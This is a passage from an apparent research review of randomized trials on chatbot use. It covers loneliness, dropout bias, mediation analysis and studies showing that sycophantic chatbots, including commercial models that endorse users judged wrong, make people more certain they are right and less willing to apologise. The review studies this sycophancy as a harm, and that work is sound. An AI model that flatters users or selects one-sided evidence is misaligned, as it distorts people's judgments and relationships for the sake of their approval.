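To test whether longer use causes harm, researchers could randomly assign some people a limit of 5 minutes a day and others a target of 30. People may not comply, so a gentler option is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly choose some participants to receive reminders or small payments for chatting more. They then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't, regardless of how much each person chatted. If reminders raised average use from 5 to 8 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.03 points, dividing 0.03 by the 3 extra minutes would give an effect of 0.01 points per minute for people who chat more because of reminders. This calculation assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only through chatting, and that nobody chats less because of them.

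A trial that used reminders to increase chatbot use would have to be large. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, each additional standard deviation of chatting time was associated with a 0.034-point difference in loneliness. If that whole link were causal and reminders could raise use by a full standard deviation, a trial with the same precision would need about 2,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

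No published chatbot trial seems to have randomly assigned minutes of use. The closest is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 Americans to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses to help them abstain. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day arm than in the one-day arm (p = 0.028).

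This is evidence that ordinary use can make people a little lonelier, but not that each extra minute does. If each extra minute did, people who had used AI more each day should have benefited more from giving it up, but the benefit was about the same regardless of daily use. It was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. These patterns are only hints, because neither daily use nor account age was randomly assigned, and people estimated their own daily use.

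In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared British participants who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks with others who had only one conversation. The odds that someone chose to say goodbye to the chatbot were twice as high after the month of use as after the single conversation. But Kirk and colleagues ran these as two separate trials and did not randomly assign people between them, so they describe the comparison as non-causal.

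### Dropout and exclusions

Excluding people from the analysis has the same effect as adjusting for a post-treatment variable if the assigned chatbot influenced who was excluded. The OpenAI and MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom Fang and colleagues analysed 981. They excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, returned a survey more than 72 hours late or did not keep to their assigned mode.

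A chatbot's manner could affect who broke any of these rules. For example, a dull voice might lose users with busy social lives, while an engaging voice keeps them. The dull voice's remaining users would then be lonelier on average, even if it had made nobody lonely. Similar numbers of dropouts in each arm would not rule this out, because different kinds of people may have left. People who quit before opening the app are less of a worry, because the chatbot's behaviour cannot have caused them to leave. Losing them makes the sample less representative but does not bias the comparison.

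The rule about keeping to the assigned mode also affected the arms unequally. Voice users could break it by typing, while people in the text arms had no voice function. A woman who typed so that her flatmates wouldn't hear about her divorce would be excluded from a voice arm but kept in a text arm. The 29 exclusions for typing are too few to have moved the averages much, though the far larger number of people who left for other reasons could have.

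Analysts can calculate how much missing participants could change the estimated rate of harm. Suppose they observe 39% of an arm, about the share in this trial, and 10% of those people have been harmed. The known harmed people make up 0.39 × 10% = 3.9% of the arm. The true rate is therefore between 3.9%, if none of the missing 61% were harmed, and 3.9% + 61% = 64.9%, if all of them were. Analysts cannot narrow these worst-case bounds without further assumptions. With 84.3% of an arm observed, as in the chatbot arms of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the same 10% would give bounds of 8.4% and 24.1%.

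Comparing two arms increases the uncertainty, because everyone missing from one arm may have been harmed and no one missing from the other. If outcomes in a second arm are also observed for 39% of participants, and only 6% of those observed were harmed, the arm's true rate of harm lies between 2.3% and 63.3%. The difference between the arms could then be anything from 59 percentage points in favour of the first to 63 points against it.

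The extremes are implausible, since a chatbot is unlikely to have harmed every person who stopped answering surveys. Researchers can narrow the bounds by following up a random sample of the missing people, which costs much less than following up everyone. They might, for instance, offer a larger payment for one last short survey. If 80% of that sample answer, and 12% of those who answer have been harmed, the first arm's bounds narrow from 3.9% and 64.9% to about 9.8% and 22%, ignoring sampling error.

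Most trials instead assume that the data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded answers, those who left would on average have answered like those who stayed. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on this assumption and found no significant difference in dropout between their chatbot arms. The assumption would fail if, for example, a flattering chatbot encouraged some users to quit their jobs and those users then stopped answering surveys.

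Dropout did differ between the arms of Zhao and colleagues' trial. The final survey reached 85.9% of people in the 14-day arm and only 74.3% of those in the one-day arm, perhaps because the longer abstinence earned a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. A quick calculation shows how much this might matter for an effect of 0.10 standard deviations measured at the end of the trial. If the missing people in the 14-day arm were a quarter of a standard deviation lonelier than those who stayed, and the missing people in the one-day arm were a quarter less lonely, the effect would vanish:

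0.25 × (14.1% + 25.7%) ≈ 0.10

Opposite patterns of that size are possible, but there is no particular reason to expect them. If the missing people differed from the others in the same way in both arms, the gap between the missing people and the others would have to be about 0.86 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the final survey to allow for dropout and got similar results, though reweighting can only adjust for characteristics they recorded.

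### How mediation analysis works

Researchers who find that a chatbot affects people usually want to know how. A mediator is a post-treatment variable through which the assigned version is thought to affect the outcome. A flattering chatbot might make people prefer AI to friends for advice because it makes them feel understood, for example. The usual analysis fits two equations:

feeling understood = constant + a × flattering

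preference for AI = constant + c × flattering + b × feeling understood

In both, flattering is 1 for people with the flattering chatbot and 0 for people with the neutral one. The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part that supposedly occurs because the chatbot makes people feel understood. The direct effect, c, is the remainder. Analysts often report the indirect effect as a percentage of the total effect.

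Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* trustworthy, because *a* is just the difference between two arms. It does not do the same for *b*, because the trial did not randomly assign how understood people felt. The second equation adjusts for a post-treatment variable, so it can be biased in the same way as the adjustment for chatting time. In the invented voice trial, voice adds 5 minutes of chatting, and each minute seems to add 0.2 points of loneliness. A mediation analysis would report that voice makes people one point lonelier through longer chatting and one point less lonely by some other route, when it has neither effect.

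*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which only some students have weekly quizzes. If a student from each group studied for the same number of hours, the one without quizzes did so unprompted, so she probably likes mathematics more and will do better in the exam for that reason. Holding study time fixed therefore makes quizzes appear to lower grades, and the analysis overstates how much of the quizzes' effect came through study time. In Simonsohn's simulated data, a supposed mediator carries none of an effect, but the standard analysis attributes 100% of the effect to it.

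The mediation analysis is valid only if nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, and no amount of data from the trial can confirm this. The same results could arise because feeling understood makes people turn to AI, or because people who are comfortable with machines both feel understood by them and like asking them for advice.

The difficulty follows from the definition of an indirect effect. In *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) argue for defining it without reference to any particular statistical model. In terms of potential outcomes, the indirect effect on one user of the flattering chatbot is the difference between her actual preference and the one she would have if the chatbot flattered her just as much but she felt only as understood as the neutral chatbot would have made her feel. Nobody can observe that second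 preference, in her or anyone else.

### Anthropomorphism as a mediator

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. In the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start anthropomorphized the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported a greater impact on their social lives. They conclude that the chatbot affects people's social lives through anthropomorphism.

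The researchers measured the desire for company, the anthropomorphism and the impact all within one arm, so every link in this chain is a correlation, not an effect of random assignment. Enjoying conversations with Replika might lead someone both to describe it as more humanlike and to say that it has done a lot for them. Or the impact may have come first, if someone who got through a bad fortnight with Replika's help then began to think of it as a person.

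Two features of the study somewhat strengthen the claim. The researchers measured the desire for company before participants knew their task, so the task can't have caused it. They also tested for the same relationships among the people playing word games, which can show whether some participants just rate everything highly.

The measure of impact also doesn't separate harm from benefit. Participants rated how harmful or helpful their task had been to their social interactions and relationships, and the researchers counted the distance from the neutral midpoint in either direction. Someone who rated the task very helpful would get the same score as someone who rated it very harmful. So even if anthropomorphism did cause the impact, this analysis would not show that it causes harm. The result may still help to predict which users will report being affected, but it doesn't show that a less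 humanlike Replika would have affected them less.

### Feeling understood as a mediator

Ibrahim and colleagues make a better-founded claim, because their analysis starts from a difference between randomly assigned groups. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Participants still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The researchers estimate that 0.22 points of this effect (59%) came from participants feeling understood by the chatbot.

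They also report that finding the conversations helpful accounts for 48% of the effect and feeling good after them for 34%. With the 59% for feeling understood, the shares add up to 141%, because the mediators overlap and the same part of the effect can be counted under more than one of them. For example, people who feel understood by a chatbot also tend to find it helpful. The 59% therefore cannot be attributed to feeling understood alone, and a chatbot that flattered people without making them feel understood would not necessarily have 59% less effect.

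The figure is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.06 to 0.38 points, or from about a sixth of the total effect to all of it. This interval is valid only if no hidden cause affects both feeling understood and preferring AI. If half of the link between the two came from a general liking for machines, the share would fall from 59% to about 30%.

### The case for mediation analysis

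Designers need to know what to change about a harmful chatbot, and mediation analysis at least makes use of data that a trial has already collected. Some of its findings are sound. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial shows, by comparing whole arms, that sycophancy makes people feel more understood. Such comparisons can also count against a mechanism. People with the sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, so greater certainty is unlikely to explain much of the shift towards AI.

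Analysts can make a mediation analysis more credible by measuring the mediator before the outcome. Zhao and colleagues used people's social lives after one week to explain their loneliness after two, adjusted for the starting levels of both, and called the analysis exploratory. The adjustment accounts for some people always being more sociable than others, but not for a participant who happened to make a new friend in the first week. Researchers can also report a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to erase the indirect effect, so that readers can judge whether such a cause is likely. Montgomery and colleagues recommend this for anyone who insists on studying mediators.

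### Trials that change the mediator

Changing the mediator on purpose is more convincing. Researchers could cross two features of a chatbot, whether it takes the user's side and whether it accurately restates the problem before answering. If restating the problem made people prefer AI even when the chatbot didn't take their side, that would be evidence that feeling understood matters in its own right. To learn whether voice does anything apart from making people chat for longer, researchers could fix everyone's sessions at ten minutes. Comparing voice with text would then be fair, because both needy users and others would chat for the same time in each arm.

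It is hard to change only the mediator, such as feeling understood. A chatbot that restates problems accurately may also give better advice. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that some obstacles remain even in experiments. One obstacle to combining experimental results is that people differ. Suppose flattery makes half of users feel more understood by one point, but feeling understood never affects whom they ask for advice. Flattery doesn't make the other half feel more understood, but if something else did so by one point, their preference for AI would rise by one point. One trial would find that flattery raises feeling understood by 0.5 points on average, and another that a one-point increase in feeling understood raises preference for AI by 0.5 points on average. Multiplying these results gives an indirect effect of 0.25 points, but the true indirect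 effect is zero for every user.

A company deciding how its chatbot should behave may not need to know what fraction of sycophancy's effect comes from restating the user's problem. A trial of restating the problem measures the effect of that change, and the company can act on the result.

### Guessing the purpose of the study

Participants may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. People who spend three weeks with a chatbot that praises everything they do, and regularly report whether they prefer it to their friends, may well suspect that the researchers are worried about flattery. Some will give the answers they think the researchers want, and others will insist that the flattery does not affect them.

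A demand effect that is the same in both arms cancels out. If everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial was equally embarrassed to admit feeling empty without ChatGPT, the dependence scores would all be too low, but the difference between voice and text would be correct. Bias arises when the arms give participants different hints about what the researchers expect. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which version they had, which helps, but people can still notice that a chatbot always agrees with them.

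Trials of giving up AI are particularly prone to bias from participants' expectations, because everyone knows what they have given up. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues asked their comparison arm to abstain for a day rather than not at all. Still, someone who has gone without AI for two weeks has more reason to expect a change than someone who stopped for a day. Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day arm reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than people in the one-day arm. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the arms did not differ significantly in time, messages or sessions. This discrepancy may have arisen because participants cut down on other assistants, because the records come from fewer people, or because participants exaggerated how little they used AI. However, participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably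 also have said that they felt happier, and the trial found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Observing behaviour partly solves the problem of biased questionnaire answers. Kirk and colleagues let people choose at the end of the study whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% of those who had used it for a month did so. These people had also reported more sadness at the end of their conversations (65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the rest), so the questionnaire answers did correspond to a difference in behaviour. However, relationship-seeking chatbots raised reported sadness by 6 points compared with relationship-avoiding ones, but did not significantly raise the overall rate of goodbyes. Saying goodbye is also an imperfect measure of attachment, since some people do it out of politeness.

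Researchers can measure demand effects directly by telling a random subset of participants the expected result. If this barely changes the answers, weaker hints probably don't matter much. Researchers can also ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. Montgomery and colleagues count dropping the people who guessed correctly among the practices that bias a trial. Participants are more likely to guess that a study is about sycophancy if their chatbot flatters them, so dropping them would remove more perceptive users from the flattering arm, and these may be the users whom flattery affects least.

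## Single-conversation experiments on sycophancy

Most experiments on sycophancy take an hour or less. A participant talks with a chatbot for a few minutes, or reads a single reply from it, and then answers questions or makes a decision. Few people drop out in so short a time, and researchers usually limit the conversation's length, so these experiments avoid some of the biases that affect longer trials. Their results seem to conflict. In several, a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right, but in another, people who took advice from one moved away from the choice they had been leaning towards.

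### Quarrels and the feeling of being right

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published three preregistered experiments in *Science*, with 2,405 participants. They had first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on average.

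The first two experiments used four quarrels of this kind. Each participant imagined being the writer and read one reply. The sycophantic reply endorsed what the writer had done, and the other sided with the forum's readers. Participants did not know the readers' verdict. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated, from the writer's point of view, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied how friendly the reply sounded, which made no significant difference to either rating. In the second, with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply.

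In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor quarrels, so that opinions could shift and nobody would have to relive something painful.

The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and disapproving arms in points on seven-point scales. All the differences are statistically significant.

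| Rating | Scenarios, friendliness varied | Scenarios, stated author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the disapproving chatbot rated themselves about 4.2 on being in the right, close to the middle of the scale, while people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 5.2. The difference is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6, judging by the widths of the confidence intervals. The effect on willingness to repair is smaller, at a d of about 0.26.

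Both effects were at least a third smaller in the live chats than in either scenario experiment. One possible reason is that people imagining someone else's quarrel know only what they have just read, so a single reply sways them more easily than it sways people who had the quarrel themselves and remember the other person's tone of voice and what happened the week before.

Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not significantly change how much it swayed them. Labelling advice as machine-made is therefore unlikely to protect users much. Cheng and colleagues also report that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. That finding is less secure because people formed this opinion after reading the reply, which may have influenced it.

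It is also unclear how much of the change in the live chats was harmful. In the scenarios, the forum's readers had independently judged the writer to be wrong, but nobody had judged the quarrels that people brought to the live chats. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case they deserved the endorsement, and the disapproving chatbot was persuading them to apologise without reason.

### Sycophancy against a neutral chatbot

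Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral arm because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point gap in the live chats could therefore come from endorsement, disapproval or both.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. They tested whether a single conversation about a conflict would make people think worse of the other person. For the neutral chatbot, they had a model write replies without telling it to agree or disagree, then removed language that validated or affirmed the user in a second step. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not increase blame of the other person or make participants less likely to take that person's perspective.

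If the researchers split these people evenly between two arms, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17. That is smaller than both live-chat effects Cheng and colleagues found, so sample size alone probably does not explain the different results. Much of the earlier effect may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. The results may also differ because the experiments measured different outcomes. For example, a man who cancelled dinner with his brother can come to feel better about cancelling without thinking any worse of his brother.

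A third possibility is that people again mistook neutrality for approval, which would make the two arms too similar to produce a difference. But in another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for validating them and recognizing their strengths after one conversation (d = 0.73), so they could tell the two apart.

The sycophantic chatbot did affect other outcomes when compared with the neutral one. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots, then predicted how discussing it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small and concern a conversation that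 had not yet taken place.

### Flattery and one-sided evidence

A sycophantic chatbot usually both praises the user and selects facts and arguments that support what the user already thinks. Steve Rathje and colleagues tried to separate these behaviours in the experiments on political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025).

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans in four groups talked briefly with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a chatbot told to validate their views, and one with a chatbot told to question them. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and replaced gun control with abortion,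 immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, left out the chatbot without special instructions, and only some of its chatbots supplied facts.

The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 percentage points, Iyer reports. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

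Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, and that validation made the chatbot more enjoyable. If they are right, a company that removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts would have a less enjoyable chatbot that still made people's views more extreme.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a number game to show that selective evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. A player sees the sequence 2-4-6 and guesses the rule behind it. In this version of the game, the true rule is that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something like "even numbers going up by two".

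Suppose that 100 sequences obey the true rule and 10 of those also go up by two. After seeing 2-4-6, a player is 80% sure of the narrow rule and gives the broad one the other 20%. She tells a sycophantic chatbot her guess, and it shows her a sequence that fits, such as 8-10-12. She assumes that it picked at random from all the sequences that obey the true rule. On that assumption, 8-10-12 had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule is true and a 1 in 100 chance if the broad one is. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of these chances:

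4 to 1 × (1/10 ÷ 1/100) = 40 to 1

She is now about 98% sure of the wrong rule, and her only mistake was trusting the chatbot's choice of example. An impartial chatbot would have chosen from all 100 sequences, and its example would have ruled out her guess nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such players makes no progress on average. Suppose 80% of players state the narrow rule and become 97.6% sure of it. The other 20% state the broad rule and see a sequence chosen at random from the 100. This rules out the narrow rule for 18% of all players, while the remaining 2% happen to see a sequence that goes up by two and also become 97.6% sure of the narrow rule. Average belief in the narrow rule is then (0.80 + 0.02) × 0.976 = 0.80, the same as at the start, even though most players have become more certain.

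The researchers then had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1, split across five arms. In the first arm, the chatbot chose sequences that fitted the player's guess, and in the second it chose sequences that didn't fit it. In the third, it took sequences from a list of random even numbers. In the fourth, it had instructions to praise the player's thinking but no instructions on how to choose sequences. In the fifth, it ran the game in its default manner.

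Of the players given random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those given sequences that contradicted their guess, 11.8% with the praising chatbot, 8.4% with sequences that confirmed their guess and 5.9% with the default chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, players' confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 points with the default chatbot, but fell by 56.8 points with random sequences. Most players given random sequences were still wrong at the end, but far fewer of them could have been sure of a wrong answer.

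Batista and Griffiths call the discovery rates for the default and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, but they allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either rate. Their preregistered comparison of confirming and disconfirming sequences found no significant difference in discovery (p = 0.14). The gap between the default chatbot and random sequences is much more convincing, although that comparison was exploratory. More people in the random arm failed to give a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming arm), but the missing ratings are far too few to explain a 62-point difference in the change in confidence.

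The praising chatbot did no worse than the default one, which fits Rathje and colleagues' conclusion that flattery affects beliefs less than the choice of evidence does.

### Advice that narrows disagreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested chatbot advice on 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares and how much money to share with a stranger. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of these decisions, many with real money at stake. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to choose without a chatbot or to talk first with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had identical instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're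 leaning". Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The share was 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

The main outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, such as towards giving the stranger a lot and towards giving little or nothing. If chatbots push people further the way they already lean, the gap should widen. Without a chatbot it was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103, so the gap changed by

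−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

and fell to about 0.81. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 1.00, which is not significantly different from the gap with no chatbot. More sycophancy had cancelled nearly all of the narrowing.

On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked with the ordinary chatbot were more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Careless choices could also narrow the gap, since people who answer at random have similar averages whichever way they leaned, but they wouldn't make people more accurate. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that people learned useful information, although the chatbot slanted it in their favour.

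They propose that users expect the slant and allow for it. Suppose the best choice is to invest $50 out of $100, and a chatbot shifts its advice by $10 towards whatever the user favours. It recommends $40 to a cautious user and $60 to a bold one. If both know about the shift, they correct for it and invest $50. If the chatbot instead shifts its advice by $20 and they correct for only $10, they invest $40 and $60. If the two users had been planning to invest $20 and $80, the advice has still brought their choices closer together.

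This account predicts that people who know chatbots well will correct for the slant better. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02), though they may differ from other people in many other ways. In Batista and Griffiths' theory, by contrast, the players do not suspect any slant. Suspicion would make them less confident but would not help them much in finding the rule, because they still would not have seen the sequences the chatbot left out.

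The gap narrowed, but when Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly social and computer scientists, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

### How the comparison arm changes the answer

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments make the same comparison. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap between people with opposite leanings was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Without the no-chatbot arm, they would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart, much as Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues did. But that arm showed that advice from an ordinary chatbot brought people closer together than no advice did.

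The chatbots described as "sycophantic" also differed in how sycophantic they were. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so their result is best read as the difference between a typical product and an unusually disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot resembled commercial products, and their other chatbot was more sycophantic. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several of the leading ones in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot.

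Batista and Griffiths compared the default chatbot with a more demanding standard, random sequences, which are close to ideal evidence and which people rarely have at hand when they want to check an idea. Because no group played without a chatbot, the experiment shows that the default chatbot was a much worse source of evidence than random examples, but not that people would have done better alone. Confidence rose by 5.4 points from the first round to the third, but it might also have risen in people who simply thought about 2-4-6 for a few minutes.

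The choice of comparison group does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Rathje and colleagues also had a control group that received no advice on the topic and talked about pets instead. Compared with that group, people who used a chatbot told to be sycophantic became more extreme in their political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on the gap compared with no chatbot. Neither team found that ordinary chatbots pushed people further in the direction they already favoured.

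### Differences in task and outcome

The choice of task may explain some of what remains. A chatbot can explain compound interest to someone deciding how much to save, which may correct a mistake whether the person is inclined to save more or less. For a family quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can offer much less independent information. It has plenty of facts about gun control, but many users have held their opinions for years and may consider them part of who they are.

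Conlon and Schwardmann's results offer only limited support for this explanation. They found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. But their moral tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, which is very different from admitting that one treated a sister badly. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

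The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been immediately after a chatbot had told them that they were right or wrong, so people may partly have been repeating what it said. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded what people chose, often with money at stake. They also asked how confident people were, and confidence rose after conversations with the ordinary chatbot, as it did in the number game. If they had measured only confidence, this rise might have looked like a sign of harm. But accuracy also rose on tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the added confidence was justified there, though this can't be checked on matters of taste or values.

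No experiment has varied the task and the outcome while keeping the chatbots the same, so how much the task and the outcome each contribute to the remaining disagreement is unknown. A useful next step would be to repeat the live chats about quarrels with two more arms, one in which people talk to a neutral chatbot and one in which they write about the quarrel for the same length of time without a chatbot.

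### Whether people want more sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users like it. In the live chats, people were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the disapproving one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

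Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference in the other direction. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was not significant at the usual threshold. The opposing findings are compatible because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. People seem to prefer supportive chatbots to neutral or critical ones, but not to want much more support than current products give. That would leave companies with little incentive to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

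### From intentions to later conduct

Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair only as an intention stated minutes after the conversation. The live chats were about past quarrels, so some participants may have made up with the other person long before the experiment, while others may have lost touch.

Their closest measure of behaviour comes from an exploratory analysis of the letters that participants wrote to the other person. With the sycophantic chatbot, 50% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% in the other arm. The difference is large, and writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box. But in the scenario experiments the recipient was imaginary, so participants didn't risk being ignored or criticized further, as they might with a real person.

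A half-point drop in willingness could easily change conduct only slightly. Suppose 44% of people with the disapproving chatbot would go on to apologize, and each one-point drop in willingness lowers that share by 8 percentage points. The half-point drop would then lower it to 40%. An experiment would need about 2,400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the live chats had about 400 in each arm. The effect on conduct could also be larger than the ratings suggest, if a single missed apology leads people who quarreled to stop speaking for years.

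In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives but did not measurably change how much time they spent with others (d = −0.03). The trial did not test apologies, but its results are a reason not to assume that people who change their questionnaire answers will also change their behaviour.

Participants had money at stake in many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, so their choices are better evidence of conduct than stated intentions are. But they made these choices right after the conversation, before they could sleep on the advice or ask a friend about it. To find out whether a single conversation changes what people do about a quarrel, researchers could recruit people in an ongoing quarrel and contact them again two weeks later. They could ask whether the two people have spoken since, who approached the other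 first and, if both agree to take part, whether the other person remembers it the same way.

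## Trials of sycophantic and human-like chatbots over several weeks

The effect of a flattering or affectionate chatbot might build up over twenty conversations or wear off as people get used to it, and a trial has to last for weeks to show which. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial on human-like design in 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran one on sycophancy in early 2026. In both, the chatbot's manner clearly changed how people felt about the chatbot, but its effects on the rest of their lives were small or undetectable.

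### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults who matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, and reported results for 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with identical instructions on tone and format. The challenging chatbot also received a hidden message, written as if by the user, asking it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

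People with a chatbot had four conversations a week, each at least seven turns long. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations. Participants chose from 16 topics that the researchers had built around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical agreement could do real damage in such conversations. It would probably have less effect on someone who mostly asks for recipes.

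Only one of the trial's four main outcomes differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral arms. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed people's preference for friends and family over their chatbot as advisers by 0.37 points (d = 0.19). It did not significantly change how understood people felt by others (d = −0.08), their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they may be wrong (d = 0.01), or how far above the average person they rated themselves (d = 0.06). Rathje and colleagues did find that people rated themselves further above average after a single conversation, so this effect may be short-lived, or it may depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

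Ibrahim and colleagues say that people became nearly as likely to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. But the difference between the arms appeared early and then persisted, so one week of sycophancy may have had much the same effect as three. People's feeling of being understood by the chatbot did grow slightly over the three weeks in both arms, and it grew faster in the sycophantic one.

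Two shorter experiments help explain why this feeling might matter for friendships. In one, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from a conversation about it with either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from a person than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical advice. In the experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) but not on practical advice (d = 0.07). Sycophancy therefore seems to add the emotional support people usually want from friends, without making the chatbot's practical advice more useful.

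### Satisfaction with other people

Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, a gap equivalent to one person in five answering one point lower. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.022), but the measure was exploratory, so another trial needs to confirm the result.

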